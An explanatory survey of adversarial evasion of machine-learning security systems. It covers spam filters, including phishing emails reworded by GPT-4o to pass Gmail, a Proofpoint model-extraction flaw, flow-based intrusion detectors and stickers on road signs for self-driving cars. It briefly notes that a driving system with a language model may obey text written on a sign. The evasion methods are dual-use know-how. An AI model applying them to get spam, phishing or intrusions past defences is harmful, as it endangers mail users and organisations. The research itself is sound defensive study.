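| Adds up to 200 characters' worth of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter seems to recover almost fully from attacks that add words, but only if its operator can predict exactly what the spammer will do and the spammer assumes that the filter hasn't changed. Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that the spammer has perfect knowledge.

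Dalvi and colleagues also let spammers and the filter take repeated turns, and the word-adding game never stabilized. Once spammers adopted a harmless word, it became common in spam, so the retrained filter counted it against a message. The spammers then dropped the word, and after the next round of training it looked harmless again. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

### Finding good words without the weights

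Lowd and Meek measured what a spammer could do without knowing the weights. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled by May 2004. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Part of that high rate comes from users' labelling mistakes, and the filters were easier to attack at 5%.

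A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words to add to a message. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them that unusual words had become evidence of spam. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The most effective words were those much more frequent in news articles or newsgroup posts than in a public archive of spam. With the right source of ordinary English, 112 of these words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 were enough for the maximum entropy filter.

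A spammer who can see the filter's verdict on test messages does much better. The spammer starts with one accepted and one blocked message, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so the blocked one is only barely blocked. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that gets it accepted is a good word. To find the strongest good words, the spammer also collects spammy words and adds a good word and a spammy word together. If the message is still accepted, the good word outweighs the spammy one.

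| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The more accurate filter was easier to beat than naive Bayes once the spammer could query it, because it gave some words very large weights. Forcing the weights to be smaller raised the number of words needed to beat it by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

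Whether 60,000 test emails are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. They doubt that randomly misclassifying some emails to confuse the spammer would help much, since the spammer can send each test several times and average the results, while the operator has to accept the extra mistakes.

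Retraining worked much better. When Lowd and Meek added words from a 1,000-word list to spam, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on a set of 5,000 messages that included altered spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the attack still used the same list after retraining. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

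Retraining can also make a filter misclassify legitimate mail, because it learns to treat ordinary words that appear in a lot of spam as evidence of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which a filter exposed to spam containing such words began to label too many messages as spam. The researchers proposed ignoring common words, or giving more weight to words that outsiders are unlikely to associate with a particular recipient. The second idea makes sense for a personal filter, but a mail provider that trains one filter for millions of people can't tailor it to one recipient's vocabulary.

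### How many queries does a good attack need?

The word-list attacks find a message that gets past the filter, but not necessarily the best one. A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), works out how many queries a spammer needs to find a message close to the best possible one. The spammer starts with an ideal sales pitch that the filter blocks, another message that it accepts, and a penalty for each change to the pitch. Removing the product's name, for instance, would carry a larger penalty than removing most other words.

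If the filter scores messages by a weighted sum of features, and those features can take any value, the spammer can estimate every weight by changing one feature at a time until the filter's decision changes. The evasion that takes the least effort then changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to the effort of changing it.

Word features usually record only whether a word is present, which makes the filter's weights much harder to learn. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the spammer can find a good message without learning the weights. The spammer starts from an accepted message, lists every difference between it and the ideal pitch, and tries to undo one difference or to replace two with a single new one. If the filter still accepts the message, the spammer keeps the change and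 repeats the process.

Lowd and Meek prove that when every change counts equally, this search finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the smallest evasion for the invented message adds 13 words, the search will find one with at most 26 changes.

The proof assumes the attacker can submit any combination of features. Lowd and Meek think attackers in many domains can make educated guesses about the features, but acknowledge that in others the mapping from objects to features may be too hard to determine.

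### Turning a list of words into an email

This obstacle is only partial for email. An attacker can add words to the end of a message, and if the filter only records which words occur, each new word switches on one feature without changing the others. The sufficient condition that Pierazzi and colleagues proved therefore roughly holds for adding words, so a successful feature-space attack that only adds words corresponds to a real email. However, the feature vector doesn't record word order, so it doesn't guarantee a message that anyone would want to read. Removing words is harder than adding them because the sales pitch needs some of them.

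Thirteen unrelated words after an offer may make a recipient suspicious, and a filter can look for such lists. Lowd and Meek suggested hiding the words in plausible text, by searching the internet for paragraphs that contain many of them or by having a language model write sentences around them. They did not test how well this would work.

The connecting words in the added sentences can raise the spam score. If the thirteen good words come with 60 connecting words that average +0.03 each, the score becomes 6 − 6.5 + 1.8 = 1.3. The filter then blocks the message again, and the spammer has to fit three more good words into the text. When Dalvi and colleagues replaced words with synonyms instead, they took the synonyms from a lexical database and gave each one the same penalty, whether or not it suited the sentence. Some of the 408 messages that evaded the ordinary filter may therefore have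 read very oddly.

Spammers can evade filters without making a message harder to read by adding text that the filter processes but the recipient cannot see. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) traces research on hidden text back to 2004, and cites a 2008 defence by Bergholz and colleagues that used optical character recognition to help detect it. Optical character recognition extracts text from an image, so what the recipient sees can be compared with what the email's code contains. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), based on 2.9 million phishing emails from an industry reporting system, describes invisible text as routine and removes it before analysing what victims see.

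Neural-network filters can take word order into account, so a bare list of words may affect them less predictably. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six deep-learning filters at the level of characters, words, sentences and AI-generated paragraphs. One of their methods chooses what to change using attention weights, internal values that indicate how strongly the network draws on each word. A spammer would need the filter itself or a good copy to read these weights.

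### What the sender can observe

In a query attack, the attacker needs to see the filter's verdict. With a test account at a public mail provider, the attacker can see whether each message lands in the inbox or the spam folder, but not its score. Attackers usually get less feedback from a company's mail gateway because outsiders have no mailbox behind it. They may learn that a message arrived only if someone replies or clicks the link.

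A product from Proofpoint, which sells such gateways, could reveal much more. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code for an attack they had presented at DerbyCon, a security conference. The code used scores from Proofpoint's system to train a copy of its scoring model.

The scoring details leaked through bounced emails. Proofpoint's software wrote details of its spam scoring into the headers of messages it passed on to a customer's mail server. If the recipient's address did not exist, that server could return the message to the sender with the scoring details still attached. An attacker could therefore send emails to invented addresses, collect the scores and train a model to predict them. The attacker could then study that model without sending Proofpoint any more mail.

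AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers used what they learned from the copy to craft malicious emails that the live system did not detect. Its description gives no success rate. The US standards agency NIST published the flaw in March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an interim value that did not directly determine whether a message was blocked, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adapted to each recipient in real time. Proofpoint advised customers to reject invalid addresses at the gateway, so that nothing would bounce, and said they could also remove the scoring headers.

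Proofpoint had an obvious interest in downplaying the flaw, and an interim score can still guide an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final score. But the company was right that copying one scoring engine does not reproduce the whole product. A copy also goes out of date, and the attacker needs new scores to detect this.

### What spammers and phishers do in practice

Pearce and Landers were security researchers, and there is little evidence that criminals do anything so elaborate. Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry on "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that they could not identify any attacker who had used gradients in a real attack. This fits the tricks that researchers have seen in real mail, such as misspelled words, padding and invisible text, because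 none of them requires any calculation.

But this is weak evidence that filters are safe from systematic attacks. Criminals don't publish their methods, and nobody can tell from an email how its author chose the words. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best. Against a filter that adds up word weights, the two approaches differ less than they seem to. The weights are the gradient, so a spammer who keeps track of which words get messages through is estimating it by hand.

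### Phishing emails reworded by language models

Lowd and Meek suggested using a language model to produce plausible text, which has since become easy. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to reword only the subject and body of phishing emails so that they would get past detectors while still asking for the same information. The researchers sent both versions of each email to test accounts and recorded whether Gmail put them in the inbox or the spam folder.

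Gmail missed 11 of the 600 original phishing emails (1.8%). After a model reworded the emails, Gmail missed 41 (6.8%) under one way of instructing the model and 117 (19.5%) under another. The other two conventional filters tested, Proofpoint and the open-source SpamAssassin, also detected fewer of the reworded emails.

The originals relied on words such as "urgent" and "large payment". The new versions sounded like routine account administration, with words such as "membership" and "confirmation". The rewording removes positive weights from the naive Bayes score and adds negative ones. It also makes the email more plausible to the recipient, whereas padding makes it less plausible.

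Because the sender information stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that wording affects the decisions of deployed filters. It is less reliable as an estimate of how much phishing reaches real inboxes. The original emails came from an existing research collection and were at most 350 characters long. A few hundred test emails also lack much of the evidence that a large campaign produces, such as complaints from thousands of recipients. That may be why 1.8% of even the unaltered phishing got through, while *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* gives a miss rate of 0.1% for Google's filters on spam in general. On the other hand, the language model did not use Gmail's verdicts to improve its wording, whereas a phisher with a test account could reword each blocked email and try again.

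Some results with research classifiers are more encouraging for defenders. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that preprocessing the text is effective for detecting phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. The test used only 88 emails, which the researchers picked by hand from about 300 because the models' safety training had made many of the others unconvincing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector built with language models that reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 machine-written emails aimed at particular people, although it was trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail.

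These results are consistent with the Gmail test, because a language model that writes a convincing phishing email was not necessarily told to evade a filter. Afane and colleagues explicitly told theirs to. They propose adding reworded emails to the training data of future filters, much as Lowd and Meek recommended in 2005. This remedy faces the same difficulty now as it did then, because a phisher can ask for a new style of rewording faster than an operator can collect and label examples of it.

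## How are network intrusion detectors evaded?

A network intrusion detector looks for attacks in the traffic between computers. An attacker has less control over this traffic than a spammer, who writes the whole email that a filter examines, because the attacker's operating system, the network and the computer at the other end all affect what reaches the detector.

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual situation, in which an attacker has already taken over a computer inside an organisation and wants to extend that control without raising an alarm. The organisation's router forwards traffic to the detector, which sends alerts to the security staff. Early detectors searched packet contents for patterns that people had written by hand. Encryption now hides much of that content, and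 inspecting every packet takes a lot of computing power, so many detectors work on flow records, which summarise each connection with figures such as its duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction.

### From a command to a verdict

Verkerken and colleagues use the example of a port scan, in which the attacker tests which services a machine offers. The scanning program has a speed setting. A slower scan produces different packets and flow records, and the setting affects the detector's verdict only through these changes.

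| Step | Who controls it | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Command on the attacker's computer | The attacker, within the privileges of the account | The name of the tool and its options, which the packets need not contain |
| Packets on the network | The attacker's system, the network and the other computer | Nothing by design, though the network may delay or drop packets |
| Capture at the router | The defender | Traffic that does not pass through the router |
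| Flow record | The defender | Packet contents, their order, and most individual sizes and times |
| Feature vector | The defender | Any fields that the defender leaves out |
| Verdict | The defender | Everything except a class or a score |

Verkerken and colleagues left addresses, timestamps and a few other fields out of their own detectors' inputs, because models tend to use these fields as shortcuts. They also replaced each port number with one of three broad types.

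As with software, nobody can run this chain backwards, and its output isn't fully predictable either. If the network drops a packet, the sender may retransmit it, so the same command yields a different record. A command can therefore lead to a range of feature vectors, although each recorded packet trace has exactly one.

### Which feature values can real traffic have?

Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues describe three kinds of domain constraint in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. A feature may allow only certain values, such as 0 or 1. Its value may depend on another feature; for example, only TCP flows can have TCP flags. Or it may be outside the attacker's control, like a packet's round-trip time.

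Their program learns the dependencies from data. It treats the protocol as a primary feature, meaning one that limits the values of the others:

xₖ = 1 ⇒ x₁ ∈ Y₁ and x₂ ∈ Y₂ and … and xₙ ∈ Yₙ

If a flow uses protocol k, every other feature i must have a value from its permitted set Yᵢ. The program allows a feature with a protocol if the two occur together at least once in the training data. On the long-standing NSL-KDD benchmark, it found 112 features that can occur with TCP, but only 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP, which are simpler protocols.

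The attack has white-box access and repeatedly changes whichever feature most influences the verdict. When a change breaks a rule, the attack adjusts the other features to make the vector valid again. For example, if it changes the service of a UDP flow from TFTP to FTP, it also switches the protocol to TCP, which FTP requires, and sets to zero all features that a TCP flow cannot have.

The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as similar attacks on image classifiers. In one run on NSL-KDD, they changed about four of the 123 features on average. They disguised nearly all denial-of-service attacks, probes and remote break-ins as benign traffic, but only 4% of the attacks in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights. Even when the attacker could change only five features, chosen at random, about half the attempts worked. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that the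 constraints of network traffic don't appear to make detectors more robust.

This is good evidence that many permitted vectors lie on the benign side of the boundary. But Sheatsley and colleagues did not generate traffic, so their results don't show that an attacker could produce those vectors. A flow that switches from TFTP to FTP may be valid, but an attack on a flaw in a TFTP server would no longer reach its target. The rules also connect each feature only to the protocol, so rules of this form would not exclude the impossible padded flow with 6.62 packets. The detectors were fairly weak too, classifying only about three quarters of the test data correctly without any attack.

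### Four places to make a change

A researcher who wants to test a detector can intervene at several points in the chain.

| Place | What changes | Access a real attacker would need | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vector | The numbers the model receives | Control of the detector's preprocessing | Values that no traffic could have |
| Flow record | A duration or packet count, along with the features that depend on it | Control of the software that writes the records | A consistent record that matches no real conversation |
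| Captured packets | The size, timing or number of packets in a recording | Control of the router, or a way to send exactly these packets | The network and the other computer would have reacted differently |
| Attacker's own computer | The command, its options or the tool | Often just an ordinary account | The new traffic may not evade the detector |

Apruzzese and colleagues explain that a real attacker who wants a connection to last longer has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses during communication. An attacker who could edit the recorded duration directly would already control the detector and would have easier ways to disable it.

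Attacks on captured packets are a compromise. The 2021 attack by Han and colleagues changes the time between packets, pads their contents, alters a header field that limits how far a packet can travel, and adds requests to open connections that are already open. A simpler 2024 attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi requires no knowledge of the model and no queries. It adds a few random bytes to UDP packets and to TCP packets flagged for prompt delivery. It keeps every packet below the maximum length and recalculates the checksum, which the receiver uses to detect damaged data. The detector's own software then turns the altered packets into flow records.

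elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, reran this padding attack with its published code on recordings of real malware traffic. They counted an attempt as successful only if the detector had classified the original traffic correctly.

| Detector | Success with padded TCP packets | Success with padded UDP packets |
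|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| Convolutional neural network | 0% | 38.4% |
| Plain neural network | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% |

These rates are high for an attack that doesn't target particular features, but two of the four detectors withstood it completely. All four had detected at least 99.7% of the malicious traffic before the attack, so their ordinary accuracy didn't indicate which ones would withstand it.

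The attack edits recorded traffic and sends nothing over a network. Verkerken and colleagues object that larger packets use more bandwidth, which can change the timing and order of arriving packets, and report that the attack's creators confirmed this. The receiving program also has to tolerate the extra bytes. The operator of a botnet, a group of hijacked computers, could write the software at both ends to ignore them, but someone attacking an ordinary server doesn't control the server's software.

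### Changing the command instead

Verkerken and colleagues argue that a real attacker would first try a slightly different command, which they call a host-space perturbation. If an attacker pursues a goal G by performing operations O on a set of computers H, a host-space perturbation is any other set of operations O′ that achieves G from the same computers. It must not require more privileges than the attacker already has, and its traffic must cross the network that the detector monitors. It counts as a host-space perturbation whether or not it evades the detector.

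Verkerken and colleagues looked for studies that tried to evade a detector by running different commands on the attacker's computer. They collected 316 papers by following references and citations from six well-known works, narrowed these to 201 with a keyword search, and had two researchers examine them by hand. None of the papers had tried this, and the closest was a 2024 study by Catillo and colleagues, which used a Linux utility to delay packets as they left the machine. That method requires administrator rights and also delays harmless traffic to the same target. Only 12 of the 201 papers collected new traffic from a real network. Verkerken and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method could have missed some relevant work.

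Their main experiment used Patator, a program that guesses passwords for SSH, a service for logging in to a computer remotely. One of its options, set to 1 or 0, controls whether it reuses connections. With 1, the program keeps guessing over the same connection until the server closes it, which a standard server does after six failures. With 0, it opens a new connection for every guess. The attacker can try the same passwords either way, and switching requires changing only one character in the command.

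The researchers trained five common types of detector on benign traffic and on attacks with the option set to 1. They used corrected versions of two popular benchmarks, CICIDS17 and CICIDS18, and traffic from a home network with more than 35 active devices. Each detector recognised over 99% of the attack flows when the option stayed at 1. The table shows the percentage they recognised when the option was changed.

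| Detector | CICIDS18 | CICIDS17, trained on this attack | CICIDS17, trained on all attacks | Home network, 1 changed to 0 | Home network, 0 changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 | 22.4 | 21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0 | 49.0 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 98.6 | under 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0 | 0 | under 0.1 | 49.0 | 100 |
| Deep neural network | 0 | 0 | under 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

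All five detectors failed completely on CICIDS18, but some still worked elsewhere. On CICIDS17, the boosted trees still caught almost everything when trained on this attack alone. They missed it when trained on every attack in the benchmark, so training on more kinds of attack can make a detector worse at catching a particular one. In the home network, two of the detectors trained with the option set to 0 were unaffected when the attacker changed it to 1.

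The evidence from the home network is more direct, because the researchers ran the program on a laptop there and recorded what it sent. Neither benchmark contained the altered attack, so they generated it with a simulator set up to resemble the original network.

The intermediate detection rates are less favourable to the attacker than they look. An attacker who opens a new connection for each password guess produces one flow per guess. If a detector recognises 22.4% of the flows and its misses are independent, the chance that 20 guesses raise no alarm is 0.776²⁰, or about 0.6%. The misses are probably not independent, since the flows are so similar, but a campaign of thousands of guesses would still trigger many alerts. Verkerken and colleagues say that detectors with such rates "would be bypassed", which seems too strong, though the results at or near zero are convincing.

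### Why did one character matter so much?

Opening a new connection for every guess repeats the steps that set up a TCP connection and agree on encryption keys. This changes packet counts, byte counts and timing, but not all by the same factor. Flow duration differed more than fourfold between the two settings, while the number of acknowledgements roughly doubled. Verkerken and colleagues knew how the program worked but could not predict which features would change or by how much.

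They also tried to imitate the change without running the program. Six guesses per connection should mean about six times as many packets, so they multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and updated all the dependent features. The resulting vectors obeyed the domain constraints. They tested these vectors on detectors that had trained on the real version of the attack and recognised it almost perfectly. Two detectors recognised the imitations, but the three based on decision trees missed every one. A researcher who relied on the imitations would have reported that the attack evades these three detectors, even though they catch the real version. This is strong evidence that a vector can satisfy the known constraints without being realistic.

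The effects of other changes varied widely. Verkerken and colleagues replaced Patator with two other password-guessing programs, Hydra and Medusa, and tested them on the detectors trained on the two benchmarks. The support vector machine and the neural network detected about 90% of Hydra's traffic, while the tree-based detectors detected almost none of it. Medusa evaded most of the detectors, but the neural network trained on CICIDS18 detected 88% of its flows. Changing the number of parallel guessing threads against a single server did not affect the traffic.

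Greater privileges did not help attackers much. An attacker with administrator rights can delay, drop and duplicate packets, but only one of the ten benchmark detectors failed in 24 combinations of these conditions. The others still recognised at least 72.9% of the attack. Replacing the computer's operating system was no more effective.

Results also varied for attacks unrelated to passwords. Slowloris, a program that exhausts a web server by holding many connections open, evaded all five detectors on CICIDS17 when run with new settings. Detectors still caught between 57% and 71% of altered port scans, probably because some of them closely resembled the scans in the training data. The Patator change also reduced detection to zero for more complex models, namely two further neural networks and a detector built on a language model.

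### Is this an adversarial attack?

One could argue that these detectors failed to generalise. They had learned to recognise traffic from one setting of one program and did not recognise traffic from another. The attacker did not use the model's parameters or responses, and someone who knew nothing about machine learning could have produced the same traffic by accident. Apruzzese and colleagues had written in 2022 that evading a detector with an entirely new malware variant would defeat the purpose of an adversarial attack, which is to make small and imperceptible modifications. Giovanni Apruzzese is an author of both papers.

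Verkerken and colleagues reply that the meaning of the term has broadened. Security researchers already use it for altered malware and phishing pages whose features change a lot. An attacker wants to achieve a goal undetected and has no reason to keep the change in the feature vector small. They still require that the attacker expects the detector to catch the original command. But this makes the label depend on intention, so the same flows could come from an adversarial attack or from a lucky choice of settings.

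The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the problem is poor generalisation, the defender should collect more varied examples. Verkerken and colleagues found that adding flows from a given variant to the training data raised detection of that variant above 99.9%, with no loss elsewhere. But an attacker, unlike ordinary variation, can respond to the retraining as spammers do, by picking a tool or setting that the detector hasn't seen. Verkerken and colleagues also worry that training on every variant of one attack could make a detector worse at recognising other attacks, though they did not test this.

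None of these experiments measured success against a whole defence. The detectors classified flow records, but an organisation could also count failed logins on the server, and opening a new connection for each guess doesn't reduce that count. As Verkerken and colleagues point out, a detector that examines which computers contact each other would probably not distinguish the two settings either, because the same two machines are involved.

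### What can the attacker see?

An attacker could do better by testing several commands and keeping one that raises no alarm, but attackers normally can't see the alarms. Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways to get around this limitation.

If the detector is connected to a system that automatically blocks suspicious traffic, the attacker can infer what it flagged by checking which connections still reach an outside machine. This inference requires knowing that the blocking system exists, that it acts on the detector's verdicts, and that it would block this kind of traffic. Without automatic blocking, the attacker has to wait for staff to investigate an alert and respond, which may take a long time or never happen.

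An attacker might also gain access to the detector's logs or console, but only administrators can normally use these.

The attacker's remaining option is to buy the same commercial product as the victim and test it privately without limit. The attacker has to find out which product the victim uses, pay for it, and build a similar network. The victim may also have configured the product differently. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this feasible only for skilled and highly motivated attackers.

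Querying a detector is risky for an attacker, even when it produces feedback. Each query sends more suspicious traffic through a network that may have several other defences, and a burst of queries can trigger a simple statistical alarm. Spreading them over days or weeks gives the defender more time to notice. Yet several of the attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed allow the attacker unlimited queries. In their view, a realistic attacker changes real traffic, gets no feedback, has no access to the training data, and can only guess at some of the features the detector uses. Guessing is fairly easy, because most detectors use similar features.

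An attacker without feedback can change a command but cannot know whether the change helped. In the home network, tree-based detectors trained on attacks with Patator's option set to 1 missed attacks that set it to 0, and vice versa. An attacker who guesses wrong about the training data would switch from a setting the detector misses to one it catches.

### How hard is evasion in practice?

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that problem-space evasion of these detectors is already extremely hard. Besides the attacker's poor access, they point out that defenders may keep updating the model, and that an attacker cannot lengthen a connection while shortening all the gaps between its packets. Some changes also weaken the attack itself, for instance when delays slow down a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. elShehaby and Matrawy treat the blind padding attack as a rare practical exception.

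Verkerken and colleagues reached much the same conclusion when they reviewed the literature, but their experiments suggest that it is too general. Producing a feature vector chosen in advance is very hard, but an attacker who changes a command only needs one that the detector misclassifies, and the benchmark detectors misclassified many. Finding such a change reliably without feedback is still hard. Detectors trained on many tools and settings would presumably misclassify fewer, but nobody has measured how many fewer for the products that organisations use.

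### Leaving out the features that attackers can change

The constraints on attackers can also guide the design of a detector. elShehaby and Matrawy give each feature a perturb-ability score, which estimates how easily an attacker can change it while keeping the traffic valid and the attack working. The score is the geometric mean of five factors:

PS = (P₁ · P₂ · P₃ · P₄ · P₅)^(1/5)

| Factor | Value |
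|---|---|
| P₁, essential identity | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and services, otherwise 1 |
| P₂, number of possible values | Rises from 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature to 1 for one with 255 or more values, and is 0 if the feature never varies |
| P₃, correlation | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ, where c is the number of correlated features |
| P₄, access | 1 if the attacker can change the feature directly or through one closely related feature, 0.5 if only through several, 0 if not at all |
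| P₅, effect on the whole flow | 0.5 for features such as means, which depend on every packet, otherwise 1 |

If the longest gap between the attacker's packets is correlated with one other feature, P₃ is 0.75, the other factors are 1, and the score is 0.75^(1/5), or about 0.94. If the mean size of the attacker's packets is correlated with three others, P₃ is 0.5625 and P₅ is 0.5, so the score is about 0.78. A feature of the server's replies that the attacker cannot influence scores 0, because one zero factor makes the product zero.

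elShehaby and Matrawy call a score of 0 low and a score of at least 0.87 high. That threshold is approximately 0.5^(1/5), so a feature still counts as easy to change if one factor is 0.5 and the rest are 1. By this measure, 25 of the 47 features in one benchmark, UNSW-NB15, and 38 of the 88 in CICIDS18 have low scores.

A defender can then train the detector only on low-scoring features. This lowered a neural network's F1 score from 95.6% to 95.4% on UNSW-NB15 and made almost no difference on CICIDS18. The padding attack no longer succeeded against any of the four detectors. If a detector is already in use, the defender can instead replace the high-scoring features with neutral values, such as their averages. In a separate test on UNSW-NB15, this reduced the success rates of two numerical attacks from 19.8% and 59.7% to zero.

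However, replacing features without retraining can greatly reduce detection. On the malware recordings, the support vector machine's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 30.6% when the defender neutralised all features except the low-scoring ones. Adjusting the decision threshold and other settings afterwards restored much, but not all, of the performance.

The zero success rates are less impressive than they seem, because the attacks mainly changed features that the defence had removed. The rates also depend on attackers being unable to change the remaining features. Sheatsley and colleagues had shown that five random features can be enough for an attack, and elShehaby and Matrawy reply that their defence removes the features an attacker can change in real traffic, however many there are. But which features an attacker can change depends on the attack. Someone guessing SSH passwords has to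 use the SSH service's port, while a botnet operator who controls both ends of a connection can choose a different one.

The benchmarks may also explain some of the high accuracy. elShehaby and Matrawy replaced each destination address with its region, arguing that the region is less likely to mislead the model than the raw address. In a dataset where most attacks target a few laboratory machines, the region could still identify those machines. elShehaby and Matrawy left addresses out of the test with malware recordings, and the detectors trained on low-scoring features still performed well in that test.

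The defence was not tested against changed commands. Switching Patator's option also changed how many packets the server sent back, because the server was responding to different traffic. A feature that an attacker cannot edit directly may therefore still change when the attacker behaves differently.

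## How are autonomous vehicles misled by changes to the road scene?

An autonomous vehicle senses the road through cameras and other sensors, so anyone who puts up a poster, paints the tarmac or drives nearby can change its input. But the attacker doesn't control the weather, the car's speed or the camera's angle to the altered object, so the change has to work as these vary.

### From paint to brakes

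A pattern on a sign affects the car's behaviour only after passing through several steps.

| Step | What happens to the pattern | What the attacker does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Print, paint or projection | The printer or projector reproduces only some of the intended colours | Printing errors, dirt and wear |
| Light | The surface reflects whatever light falls on it | Sun, shadow, rain and headlights |
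| Lens | A three-dimensional scene becomes a flat image | The distance and angle of the camera |
| Sensor | Each pixel averages the light from a small patch of the scene | Exposure, blur and noise |
| Detector | A neural network draws boxes around objects and labels them | The model and its training data |
| Tracker | Software links the boxes from successive frames into moving objects | How many detections it needs and how long it remembers them |
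| Planner and controller | Software chooses a path, then steers and brakes | Other sensors, maps and driving rules |

Nobody can reverse the lens and sensor steps to recover a unique scene from an image, because a small sign nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image, and the sensor averages away detail finer than a pixel. Even an attacker who can compute the detector's gradient can paint only the sign, and the same patch of paint lands on different pixels in every frame.

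Researchers disagree about how much a detector's mistake affects the car's driving. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, argue that the mistake can grow in later steps, because perception feeds planning and control with little human oversight. They see a greater risk in systems that turn camera images directly into driving commands. The Decoder reports that a driving system containing a language model may even obey a command written on a sign. But later steps can also prevent a mistake from affecting the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites experiments by Wang and others in which an attack made the detector miss objects more than 70% of the time without affecting the complete driving system.

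### Optimising over many views

Early attacks on image classifiers optimised a single picture and often failed once the camera moved. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimising over many simulated views at once, a method they called expectation over transformation. Let x be an object's original colour pattern and x′ the altered one. A viewing condition s, such as a particular angle, distance and brightness, turns the pattern into the image s(x′). The attacker chooses a range S of likely conditions and looks for

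argmax over x′ of E_{s∼S} [ log P(y | s(x′)) − λ · d(s(x′), s(x)) ]

E is the average over conditions drawn from S, and P(y | s(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to y, the class the attacker wants. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that fools the classifier on average without standing out too much.

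At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of random conditions, renders the object under each, and uses the average gradient to adjust the pattern. Once the angle and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of colours in the pattern plus a constant, so the algorithm can easily compute gradients through the rendering. The attacker can't differentiate through a real street, but can use a good enough set of simulated views instead.

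Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be labeled espresso was labeled that way in 59 photographs. Working across a wider range of conditions generally required a larger change to the pattern, which is easier for a person to notice.

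The best-known road attack of this period put stickers on stop signs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a version against object detectors, called RP₂. News outlets had reported in 2017 that stickers could confuse self-driving cars, but the researchers had tested only research models, not commercial vehicles. The paper reports a 63.5% success rate at hiding the sign from a model the researchers had full access to, and 18.9% with the same stickers against other models.

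### A hundred chances to see a sign

Success rates like these count individual images, whereas a car films a sign continuously as it approaches. An object of width W at distance Z spans f · W / Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,200, a stop sign 0.75 m wide spans 15 pixels at 60 m and 90 pixels at 10 m. At 60 m, each pixel averages over 5 cm of the sign's width, blurring any finer detail in a sticker. At 10 m, a pixel covers less than 1 cm, so the detector receives a quite different pattern from the same sticker.

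A car travelling at 15 m/s covers the 50 m between these points in 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, its camera takes 100 pictures of the sign. If the stickers hide the sign in each frame with probability 0.99, independently of the other frames, the chance that they hide it in all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To hide the sign in every frame on nine approaches out of ten, the stickers would need to work in about 99.9% of frames.

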